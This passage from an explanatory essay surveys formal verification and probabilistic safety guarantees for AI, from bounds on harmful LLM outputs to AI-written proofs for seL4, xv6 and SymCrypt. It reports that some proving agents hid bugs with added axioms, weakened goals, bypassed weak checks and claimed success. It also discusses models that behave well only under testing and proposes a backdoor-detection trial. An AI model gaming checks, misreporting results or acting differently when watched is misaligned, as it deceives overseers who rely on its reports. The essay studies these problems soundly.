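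The method worked on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters and took about two minutes per prompt. The size of the network matters little because the verifier only runs it and never bounds its internal values. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable answer was above 10 percent. For Llama-3.3-70B, they proved that 279 of 300 prompts designed to elicit toxic text were risky and one was safe, and could not settle the other 20. The checker was a neural network classifier, so "toxic" here means that it gave the text a high score.

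They also examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one such model, the reasoning often contained a secure draft of the code, but in 49 percent of those cases the final answer was provably more than 10 percent likely to be insecure. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

The method has two serious limits. Answers could be no longer than 32 tokens, because the number of beginnings to explore grows with length. The method also can't certify very low risks. To prove a risk below one in a billion, a verifier would have to explore all but a billionth of the probability, but for the safest model on the toxicity test, an average of 22 percent remained unexplored.

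Proving that a model is dangerous is easier than proving that it is safe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) steer a search towards harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. Even if the steering works badly, the total is a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. The method can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but a total near zero doesn't show that it is safe.

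### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. If researchers understand the algorithm a network has learned, they may be able to prove properties of the network without checking every input.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested 102 strategies for proving how well a model performs. They used 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, that had learned to output the largest number in a list. The simplest strategy runs the network on every possible input and counts the right answers. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs.

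A shorter proof can rely on how these networks work: they give more weight to larger numbers, then copy the number with the most weight. The verifier checks how strongly attention favours the larger number in each of the 4,096 (64²) possible pairs, checks the copying separately, and combines the worst results from the two checks. This is much faster, but the worst attention and the worst copying may never occur on the same input, so the proven accuracy is lower. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network gave shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The proofs can therefore also be used to test explanations, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) develops further.

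The main obstacle was noise, the small errors with no apparent structure that a trained network's weights contain alongside the pattern researchers can explain. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all these errors add up in the same direction. A hundred independent errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but the worst case is 100, and this overestimate compounds from one step to the next.

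Follow-up work has stayed limited to small tasks. In 2024, Wilson Wu and others applied the method to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. But the task has only 14,400 inputs, so checking them all was already practical. Researchers have yet to produce a compact proof about anything a real language model does with ordinary text.

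### Estimates that people can revise

Gross and colleagues suggest considering a typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has made this its main project. In its estimates, ARC assumes that the unanalysed parts of a network are unrelated unless given a reason to think otherwise.

*Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition holds on one input in a million, so if they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who understands this structure can estimate that chance with about 3 million samples, while blind testing would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true chance is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. ARC would revise the estimate once someone noticed the connection.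 Until then, the estimate would be dangerously low, an error that a valid proof would rule out.

ARC conjectures that for any network there is an explanation that makes such estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its strongest published evidence is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies simple networks with random, untrained weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. The method calculates the averages and correlations of the values in each layer without running any inputs through the network. It also calculates statistics that describe how those values depart from a bell curve.

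With four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the best versions had about a tenth to a hundredth of the squared error of sampling for the same computation. They did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, the method's error stayed below 30 percent for events with a probability of about two in a million, which that many samples would almost certainly miss. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

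Trained networks are the real test of the estimates, because training creates the kind of connections that the estimates assume are absent. ARC had earlier studied rare outputs of language models. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the model's internals beat simple sampling there too, but the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

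The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to watch a network's structure form during training and use what it learns to improve its estimates. Watching training might also help with deliberately disguised networks, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. But one ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using such structure to improve estimates. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. He writes in *returning to arc* that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

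### What samples can guarantee

Sampling works on a model of any size, and the mathematics is simple. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

To support a rate below one in a billion, testers therefore need about three billion trials without a failure. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of this calculation, which gives about 3.7/n at the same confidence.)

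A service that answers a billion requests a day would reach three billion trials in three days, although at one failure per billion it would still fail about once a day. Judging the answers is harder than collecting them. If the checker misses half of all failures, the true failure rate could be twice the bound.

The trials must also come from the conditions in which people will use the model. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the prompt. Suppose that one prompt in a trillion produces instructions for a weapon. Three billion random prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The assumption also fails if a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, however many trials it passes. Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware when people are evaluating them. Testing on real requests would help, but a model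 could still wait for a rare opportunity that hasn't come up yet.

Conformal methods rely on a similar assumption. Testers measure a model's error on 999 cases and take the largest error as a limit. If the next case comes from the same source, the chance that its error exceeds the limit is at most one in 1,000. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier NNV includes a conformal method that scales to larger networks than its exact methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

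Randomised smoothing offers some protection against attackers. Suppose a filter must decide whether a 100-word prompt is harmful. The software makes thousands of copies of the prompt, hides each word in each copy with 90 percent probability, and takes a majority vote of the filter's decisions. An attacker who replaces one word affects only the 10 percent of copies in which that word is visible, so if "harmful" had 65 percent of the votes, it keeps at least 55 percent. Replacing two words can affect 19 percent of the copies, which could overturn the majority, so the guarantee fails. The filter is also less accurate because it sees only about ten words in each copy. Marzari and colleagues note that smoothing depends on restrictive assumptions about noise or applies mainly to classifiers. It doesn't suit open-ended answers because two long answers rarely match, so there is no majority.

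Sampling can give strong evidence that a model is unsafe. Wadhwa and colleagues applied their verifier to 300 random prompts, each combining a request for someone's email address with hostile instructions. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that, for each of five models, at least 42 percent of such prompts had more than a 10 percent chance of revealing a real address from a leaked collection. Results about safety are often less precise. *Lumos* (2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ten prompts combined with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and could only place the average chance of a safe response between 39 and 90 percent.

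### Ranking the guarantees

The table runs from the firmest assurance to the weakest.

| Method | Largest model tested | Inputs covered | What a good result assures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | Toy transformers with one layer | Every input of a simple task | Accuracy is at least the stated figure |
| Bounds without sampling | First layer of GPT-2 small | One text, with tiny changes to its embeddings | A head keeps its focus |
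| Exploring all answers | 70 billion parameters | One prompt, answers up to 32 tokens | The chance that the checker objects lies within stated limits |
| Bounds with a sampled error estimate | GPT-2 small | One text, with tiny changes to its embeddings | The next token stays the same if the error estimate is high enough |
| Randomised smoothing | No fixed limit | One text with a few words changed | The majority decision stays the same, with stated confidence |
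| Sampling and conformal methods | No fixed limit | Whatever the testers sample from | Failures are rare, with stated confidence, if use resembles the tests |
| Heuristic estimates | Random networks 256 nodes wide | Random numbers from a bell curve | A best guess that may miss hidden connections |

Sampling is the most useful of these methods for a company deciding whether to release a model, because it covers ordinary use of the actual model. It provides good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about attackers or deception. The methods with stronger guarantees cover too few inputs to make up for that weakness.

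A proof about a trained language model with several layers would change this if it covered every way of replacing up to three tokens in a 200-token prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about 10²⁰ prompts, all of them real text and far more than anyone could test.

A blind trial would be a more informative test of ARC's approach. One team could train several language models and make some of them misbehave on about one prompt in a billion. A second team would receive the weights and training records, but not the trigger or the list of altered models. If the second team could identify the altered models and estimate their failure rates to within a factor of ten, using far fewer than a billion runs, developers would have a way to measure rare failures that ordinary testing misses.

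## Can the safety requirement and the world be written down accurately?

More computing power would tighten many of the bounds discussed so far, but it would not show whether researchers had proved the right thing. A valid proof can mislead people if the specification differs from what they want, or if the world model differs from the world. Dodds worries mainly about the specification and Dickson mainly about the model. These problems are much more serious for some requirements than for others.

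### Sorting a list

Take the requirement "this program returns a sorted copy of its input". If the input is a list a and the output is a list b, a first attempt at a specification might be

b[i] ≤ b[j] whenever i < j.

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Requiring b to be as long as a rules that out but still allows a list of zeros. Requiring both lists to contain the same values would still let the program turn 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2. The specification must require every value to occur equally often in both lists. For a list of numbers, only one output then fits each input.

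Even this specification covers only the list that the program returns. A program could meet it and still take a year to finish, or send a copy of the list to a stranger. The proof also assumes that the compiler and processor work, and that any two values can be compared, which is not true of the floating-point value "not a number".

Any programmer can check a short specification by reading it and trying a few examples, but even experts make mistakes. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required everything in the output to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, even when the lists share elements.

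### Keeping aircraft apart

"The aircraft stay 500 feet apart" is less clear than it looks. Two aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically are only about 360 feet from each other, so they break the rule as worded. But ACAS X engineers would not count this as a near-collision, according to Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. Their definition requires the aircraft to come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If r is the horizontal distance and h the vertical one, the requirement is

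always, r > 500 or |h| > 100.

This is as precise as the sorting specification, but proving it requires assumptions about pilots. Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues instead treat the encounter as a game in which the other pilot can manoeuvre independently, up to a limit on acceleration. They still assume that the pilot who receives the advice follows it, accelerating vertically at no less than a quarter of gravity. At a quarter of gravity, a pilot in level flight who is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. At half that acceleration, the same gain takes about 1.5 seconds longer, and two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second cover another 1,500 feet in that time.

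Pilots sometimes don't follow the advice. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany. Both crews had received advice from their onboard systems, but one crew descended on an air traffic controller's instruction when its system had advised a climb.

The proofs also don't cover the ACAS X software directly, because its main table would produce at least half a trillion cases. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that certain regions are safe, and someone then has to check that the software's advice keeps the aircraft inside them.

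Pilots, engineers and accident investigators can check this requirement and its assumptions against records of real flights. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the main measure of the system's safety is the probability of a near-collision.

### Protecting public health

Parts of the requirement "this agent's plan does not endanger public health" are easy to formalise. A specification could forbid orders for DNA that is not on an approved list, or keep the chlorine in a water supply within fixed limits. It is even possible to write a general version:

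P(the plan causes more than N extra deaths within T years, compared with doing nothing) ≤ p.

The hard part is finding a model that can estimate this probability. Suppose the agent proposes that a city take its water from a different river. The water leaving the treatment plant might meet every limit, yet corrode old pipes and release lead into people's homes. Something like this happened in Flint, Michigan, after the city changed its water source in 2014. A model of the treatment plant would not predict the problem, nor would a model of the pipes that omitted their material.

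People also disagree about what should count as endangering health. A vaccination campaign may harm a few people through rare reactions while protecting many more. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is a vague term with controversial edge cases. One alternative they mention is to require that an AI never give advice it believes is harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

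Nobody is qualified to check the whole requirement. An epidemiologist could check a model of how a disease spreads and a toxicologist could check the limit on lead, but neither has special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. Ammann's 2026 thesis treats this as a separate research problem, which includes how to combine people's preferences when they disagree.

### What seL4's developers assume

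seL4 is one of the best-known pieces of verified software. It is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls how other programs use memory and devices. Its developers have proved that its machine code on certain processors does what its specification describes and nothing more, and that programs cannot read or change data without permission.

*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs of the seL4 kernel. On ARM processors, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as modeled and that nobody has tampered with it. Any devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are assumed to be absent or to behave correctly.

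The developers' proof that secrets can't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could flow. They know this is false because the model leaves out timing, so the proof doesn't rule out timing attacks like the one in de Moura's encryption example.

NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where seL4 began, stated when it presented the proof that timing was excluded. Five years later, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use timing to read memory that the processor is supposed to protect. The attacks therefore didn't invalidate the proof, but anyone who had taken "secrets can't leak" literally would have been wrong.

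The list of assumptions is still very useful because engineers can use it to find the few parts of the system they need to review by hand, whereas with ordinary software they would have to worry about every part.

### Where verified systems went wrong

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. The systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. The researchers found 16 bugs:

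| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code linking the verified part to networks and disks | 11 | A server erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, another tool reported that the program had passed, even if it was wrong |
| Specifications | 2 | A test could never fail, because it checked the wrong variable |

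The other specification bug shows how hard it can be to agree on what a system should do. Network faults can cause the same request to arrive twice, and IronFleet's server has code to avoid carrying it out twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicates. But an application that relied on this protection could have returned wrong results.

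*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developer advertised as formally verified. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, including one that stopped some messages from being decrypted in the latest version of Signal's encryption. By April, Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports that some of these involved wrong specifications or false proofs.

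Cryspen, the company whose verification tools Kobeissi criticises, points to the record of HACL*, an older verified library with 135,000 lines of generated code. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports "several bugs" in the library in nine years of use, which is a good record but far from perfect.

The proofs did prevent the kind of bug they were meant to prevent. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers consistent with each other, and found none. In four established systems without proofs, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems do more and have far more users. Still, protocols are hard to get right, so finding no mistakes after a long search is impressive.

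Fonseca and colleagues explain this by noting that a bug in verified code can survive only if someone makes two matching mistakes, one in the code and another in the specification or the verifier, while a single mistake is enough in code outside the proof. In the systems they studied, the risky parts were typically only a few hundred lines, and their testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An AI agent working on the internet has a much larger boundary with the unverified world, because that world includes every program and person the agent deals with.

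### Can a model allow for its own errors?

Ammann replied to Dickson in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* that a world model need not be exact, as long as the true value always falls within the range it allows. But widening that range makes the model less useful as well as safer. A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gives the example of software that might exploit an unknown security flaw. If the model can't distinguish this software from harmless code, a conservative gatekeeper has to block both, and no software can run. Another critic asked Ammann how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would be safe to assume, but no plan involving people could be verified as safe under it.

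Another option is to use several rival models at once. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) assigns a prior probability to each theory in a list of theories about the world, then updates these probabilities as data comes in. Bad luck can lower the true theory's probability for a while, but if its prior probability is P, then for any δ the chance that its probability ever falls below δP is at most δ. This follows from the same mathematics as the gambler in the casino, because 1 divided by the true theory's probability never rises on average. A gatekeeper can therefore consider every theory still above a slightly lower threshold and use the highest risk that any of them predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk will never exceed that prediction.

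The guarantee requires a lot of caution. If the true theory started at one in a thousand and δ is 1 percent, the gatekeeper has to consider every theory with a probability of about one in 100,000 or more. A single far-fetched theory could then block a harmless plan. The guarantee also fails if the true theory is not on the list. Engineers can probably list most of the ways a pilot might respond to an alert, but people planning a city's water supply might overlook lead in the pipes.

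A monitor can help with possibilities that nobody listed. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was hard to model, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs. They had no proven limit on the approximation's error, but a monitor could compare the ball's flight with the prediction and switch to a backup controller if the two diverged.

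A backup controller would work for table tennis because errors show up almost immediately and lose only a point. But lead poisoning may not show up until doctors test people's blood months later, and no backup controller can undo the spread of a virus.

### Specifying fewer harms

Advocates also propose specifying only a few harms instead of safety in general. This makes the requirement easier to check, but an AI can then find harmful plans that still meet it. For example, an agent could meet a limit on reported infections by reducing testing. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

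One proposal is to use specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by scoring higher on the measure. That removes one incentive to exploit the measure, but the system will usually have another goal, such as saving money. It will then look for the cheapest plan that meets the specification, and that plan may be cheap because it causes a harm that nobody specified.

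A broader requirement is sometimes easier to write. Nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is simple to express in terms of positions and speeds. The hard part is then the world model, which has to describe how often the car's cameras fail to detect someone.

### AI help with specifications

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. He proposes having AI turn informal requests into specifications, then testing those specifications before anyone relies on them.

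One way to test a specification starts from examples of correct behaviour. For sorting, an example might be the input 3, 1, 2 with the output 1, 2, 3. A good specification should accept this output but reject altered versions such as 1, 2 or an empty list. The first attempt at the sorting specification accepts all three, which reveals the mistake. Automated tests of this kind found the flaw in the "strong" specification for shared elements. Across the full set of specifications, they also found three that experts had labelled wrongly and two that were inconsistent.

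If a request is ambiguous, the user has to clarify it. TiCoder writes several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should include 2 once or twice. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. However, the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

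Results from 2025 and 2026 cover more realistic software. 3DGen (2025) uses AI agents to translate written standards for network data into a formal language. A verified compiler then generates the program that reads the data. This has produced programs for 20 formats, including the one that computers use to look up website addresses. Galois had much more trouble with PDF, because existing readers disagree about which files are valid. AI seems to do well when people have already agreed on what the software should do and written it down. VeriStruct (2026) also dealt with well-understood material, verifying nearly all the functions in 11 Rust modules for data structures such as linked lists and hash maps.

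In other tests, on real bugs in large Java projects, specifications that language models wrote from descriptions of the code caught one bug in eight. Those results date from 2024, and current models would probably do better. Many benchmarks of AI-written proofs don't test whether models can write accurate specifications, because they supply the specification. For example, the main test in *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, a seminar from March 2026, required the model to write code and prove it correct "given only the specification".

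Computing power can also help people find gaps in a specification when they already have a working program. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly disables parts of a program and checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing something. The tool rediscovered the IronFleet gap after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on which function it altered. An AI that made sensible changes instead of random ones would probably need far fewer attempts.

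Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right. A user can easily tell whether a list is sorted correctly, but can't tell from a few examples whether a plan for the water supply is safe. AI may be most useful here for suggesting harms that people have forgotten. For example, someone who asked a current model to criticise the water plan could learn that corrosive water can release lead from old pipes. Such suggestions would improve a specification, but no number of them can show that the list of harms is complete.

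### From circuits to cities

World models are most reliable for systems that people have designed to be predictable. Chip designers make circuits treat voltages as either 0 or 1, and aircraft have known limits on how fast they can turn. Engineers can test the parts separately, and failures usually show up soon enough for them to correct the model.

Electricity grids and supply chains are harder to model because they depend on what many people do. Ammann thinks they are still suitable where individual choices average out. If a million households each vary their electricity use independently by about 1 kilowatt, the total varies by only about 1 megawatt. But if a heatwave makes each of them use an extra kilowatt, demand rises by 1,000 megawatts. A grid model therefore has to cover events that change many households' use at once, including new ones such as a million AI assistants responding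 to the same price.

Diseases, politics and conversation are even harder to describe accurately. Scientists lack reliable equations for them, people change their behaviour in response to the AI system, and people often disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even with a perfect theory of physics, nobody could determine whether a molecule is toxic without also knowing facts about human cells.

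A city's water supply would be a good test of whether advocates can extend their methods beyond purely engineered systems, because it combines well-understood machinery with old pipes and unpredictable customers. Advocates could publish a specification and a world model for an AI that plans changes to the supply. Engineers, doctors and rival AI systems would then spend six months looking for plans that pass the checks but would harm people. Whenever these reviewers found a gap, the developers would fix it and the search would continue.

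A sceptic should judge the result by how quickly the reviewers keep finding serious gaps. If they found twenty in the first month and none in the last three, despite searching just as hard, that would be good evidence that people can write down this kind of requirement. If they were still finding several a month at the end, Dickson and Dodds would have a strong case. The developers would also have to show that the AI could still get most useful plans approved, since a gatekeeper that blocks everything would easily pass the first part of the test. The system could then run for two years while independent observers recorded every event that fell outside the model.

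## How far does AI-written proof lower the cost?

Even when people agree on a good specification, they have rarely been willing to pay for the proof. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 200,000 lines of proof for the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. If a person-year costs $200,000, verification cost about $460 per line of code. The verified C compiler CompCert took about six person-years, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

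Verification could be worth the expense. In DARPA's HACMS programme, for example, expert attackers failed to break the verified aircraft software. But at these prices, people verified only a few small, critical programs.

### What people still have to read

People can rely on AI-written proofs because proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) check every step. People still have to read the theorem, the definitions it relies on, and the list of axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof.

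The part of an AI-written proof that people must read can be a small fraction of the whole. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system kernel. The project has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, but people need to read little more than the definitions its main theorem depends on, which are about 4,600 lines written by the researchers and 21,000 lines of a standard processor model.

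Mathematicians already use AI-written proofs on a large scale. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. Xena still advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Lean itself had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that could let a checker accept a false statement.

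### From single functions to whole repositories

Early tests of AI on software required fairly little of the models. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge et al.) tested whether models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could add the hints that an automatic verifier needs to check a finished program. The best model succeeded on 68 percent of more than 750 programs.

Newer systems score near the maximum on tests of this size. CLEVER is a set of 161 problems in which a model writes both code and proofs in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that AI agents solved up to 96.2 percent of the problems whose premises were sound. They judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong. By October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had presented a system that nearly saturated current benchmarks, along with a method for generating new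 tasks from Rust programs. The improvement is large, although these scores come from different tests and don't show a single trend.

Whole repositories are harder because the proofs depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave agents 43 repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. Agents had 90 minutes per repository to write the code and prove every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.

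Many of the missing proofs needed an invariant, a fact that is true when a program starts and stays true after every step. In banking software, an invariant might be that the account balances add up to deposits minus withdrawals. An agent has to think of the invariant and then prove it through a chain of smaller results called lemmas. Ye and colleagues looked at how other agents did on specifications from a repository that GPT-5.5 had completed. The pass rate was 84 percent for specifications that needed no lemmas and 51 percent for those that needed a chain of four or more.

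The score of 27 probably understates what AI agents can do now, because some were still writing proofs when the time ran out and models have improved since. On seven hard proofs about cryptographic code, Opus 5 was about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8, and it was the only one of three models tested to finish every proof in a single session (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*).

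### The largest systems so far

Ho and colleagues were verifying parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Early in the project, they spent about six months on one layer of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. By September 2026, an AI agent could formalise, write and verify another whole algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. They don't try to measure how much of the gain came from AI, because their other tools improved too.

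The researchers estimate that verification from scratch costs a few dollars per line of Rust. That is about a hundredth of the figure for seL4, but it excludes the cost of the experts who built the tools and reviewed the specifications. The researchers also knew what to prove, because cryptography has precise published standards.

The proofs exposed a serious bug in an existing implementation of another algorithm, FrodoKEM. A function that compares two lists of numbers shifted its result by 8 bits instead of 16, so for some unequal lists it didn't return the value that means "different". The program could then return a value that depended on a secret.

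*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified a wider range of security software in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. The software is 77,700 lines long (Vaughan, 2026, *The Prover Is the Judge*). The proofs show that selected cryptographic functions are correct. For the rest of the code, they show only that it has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array.

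The largest effort by volume is OSS-Verify, from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Many libraries come with fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed them random data. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem stating that the compiled test cannot crash on any input below 64 megabytes, and Claude writes the proof. The project found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

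| Project | Code | Proof | What it establishes | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, verified by people | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | The kernel matches its specification | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | The kernel stays safe, and certain commands print only what they should | Two researchers, 102 days |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines | The code matches cryptographic standards and doesn't crash | Expert review of specifications |
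| Ada/SPARK security software | 77,700 lines | 49,280 proof obligations | No run-time errors, and some functions are correct | A twentieth to a fortieth of the supervision cost of comparable hand verification |
| OSS-Verify | 239 test programs | 180 million lines | The tests never crash on inputs below 64 MB | No hand-written specifications |

xv6 and seL4 make the most informative comparison because both are kernels. If both researchers worked on xv6 full time, they spent a little over half a person-year, compared with twenty person-years for seL4. Their proof also covers several processor cores running at once, power failures and every instruction from the moment the machine starts. However, it doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another, whereas the seL4 proofs rule out such leaks except through timing. It also doesn't show that the system will ever respond. A kernel that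 printed nothing would satisfy the theorem about output, so the researchers ran xv6 to check that it does print.

AI-written proofs are longer, too. The xv6 project has about 109 lines of specifications and proofs about the kernel for each line of kernel code, while seL4 has 23. The extra length matters less when nobody has to read the proofs, but checking them still takes time. The whole xv6 project takes about 81 minutes to build on 24 processor cores. An agent later translated the project into Lean, which halved its length and made checking about five times faster.

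### The remaining human work

The xv6 proof required much less typing from people than earlier projects did, but still a lot of thinking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave the agents prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. They found the agents good at proving a clearly stated result but poor at choosing abstractions and at planning proofs about concurrent processes.

The agents' first specifications of the file system described the contents of individual disk blocks, which made the proofs so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish them. The researchers made the agents describe files and directories instead, and the agents then completed the proofs. On some other tasks, an agent kept adding lemmas for days without making progress. The researchers usually had to discard its work, understand the problem better themselves and start again with a more precise goal.

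Asking other agents to criticise a plan also helped. One agent spent about two days redesigning the proof for part of the file system. It then exchanged the design with two reviewing agents about ten times in a few hours, and then finished the proof in two hours. So some of the planning may soon need less human attention as well.

Specifications are harder to delegate to AI than proofs. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through 1,595 sessions on one function of the compression library liblzma, while people kept control of the models and specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that does verification, also reports that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specification and modelling.

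### Loopholes and narrow theorems

An agent that can't prove a theorem may try to change the problem. An agent working on xv6 ran into a bug it hadn't recognised, so it altered the kernel and added an axiom that hid the bug. Ho and colleagues saw models try to cheat with false assumptions or weaker goals. In the Vero tests, the graders rejected 14 percent of GPT-5.5's remaining unproved specifications as cheating. Philipp reports that when the checks were weak, an agent tried to bypass them and then reported success.

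Most of these tricks are easy to block once people expect them. Vero's grader copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the repository, so edits to the specifications have no effect, and it rejects any proof that uses an unapproved axiom. OSS-Verify lets Claude fix bugs in a library, which means Claude could also rewrite the program so that it trivially can't crash. To discourage this, the system penalises changes, rewards proofs of which inputs a change affects, and logs every change for audit.

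A correctly proved theorem can also be nearly meaningless. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich thought they had a proof that files survive a power failure. When they asked an agent to archive the work, it pointed out that this part was unfinished. The theorem assumed that the machine got a fresh disk every time it restarted. The agents had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. The checker had correctly accepted the proof, but the researchers still had to fix the theorem.

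OSS-Verify's theorems are also narrow, in this case because nobody wrote the test programs to serve as specifications. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library for reading a stream of data. Its test opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it, without ever crashing. But the library compares each request with the total length of the stream instead of the length remaining, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will read 16 bytes past the end. The proof about the test is correct, but people who saw the label "verified" might assume the library was safe to use in other ways.

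Their remedy is a test program that can make any permitted sequence of calls, so a proof about the test program covers every program that uses the library correctly. They have released such tests for 29 libraries as a challenge. The proofs will be harder because they must cover sequences of any length and all the data the library keeps between calls.

### Keeping proofs up to date

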